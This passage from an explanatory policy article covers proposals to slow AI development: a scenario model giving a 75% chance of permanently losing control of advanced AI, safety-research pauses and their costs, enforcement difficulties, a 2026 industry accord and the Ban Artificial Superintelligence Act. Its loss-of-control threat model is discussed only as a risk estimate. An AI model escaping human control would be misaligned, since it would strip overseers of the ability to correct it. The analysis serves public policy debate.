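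Gan's scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering. If development continues at full speed, AI outperforms top experts at nearly every mental task 18 months later, and the chance of permanently losing control of it along the way is 75%. Meeting a monthly risk ceiling of about 1% would require safety research to cut the final model's risk by a factor of 57. This would take at least 17 months, even if all compute went to safety research. The developer also has a 30-month deadline, because a rival would need about a year to catch up. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

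One policy that can meet both starts by using all compute for safety research and then resumes development at the original pace. Because compute quadruples in a year, a developer that waits a year needs only an eighth of its compute to do research that would have taken half. At the lowest safety productivity for which this policy works, it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the service's value over five years, including all of its value in the first two. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of it would be enough, and customers would lose about 4%.

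The 75% and the speed of safety research are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured either. The result is still useful because it shows that a government promising both a low risk and a short delay is relying on a number it doesn't know.

Enforcement is another problem. Minimum shares for safety research require inspectors to tell it from capability research, but the same experiment can serve both. A risk ceiling requires assessors to estimate the monthly chance of an unprecedented event, and experts disagree widely about it. A pause on training is easier to check, but the AI Futures Project's version also stops safety research.

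### Where the proposals stand

Competition with China has been the most influential objection in American politics. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. President Trump opposes rules that could hold the industry back. In September 2026, he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. The accord relies mainly on internal and external auditors and does not limit the pace of AI development.

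The most drastic bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would stop the training and modification of any system that had used at least 10²⁵ operations, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The bill would also ban AI that surpasses people in most fields, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. The Senate and House versions are still in committee.

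The threshold would cover far more systems than the ones its supporters worry about. The bill would halt even small changes to a covered model, which might include training it to be more honest or to refuse dangerous requests. A limit on new and larger training runs would still allow this work.

The elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 and 67 votes if every member takes part, so a binding limit on the pace of AI development would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Less drastic bills, which would require the leading developers to adopt a framework for managing risk, have a better chance. Crowell & Moring report that members of both parties support them.

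Lau and colleagues expect that states may act faster than Congress. States can set power tariffs, limit pollution, and make companies liable for some kinds of damage within their borders. They have much less control over how quickly AI advances, because a company can train a model in one state and sell it in all the others.
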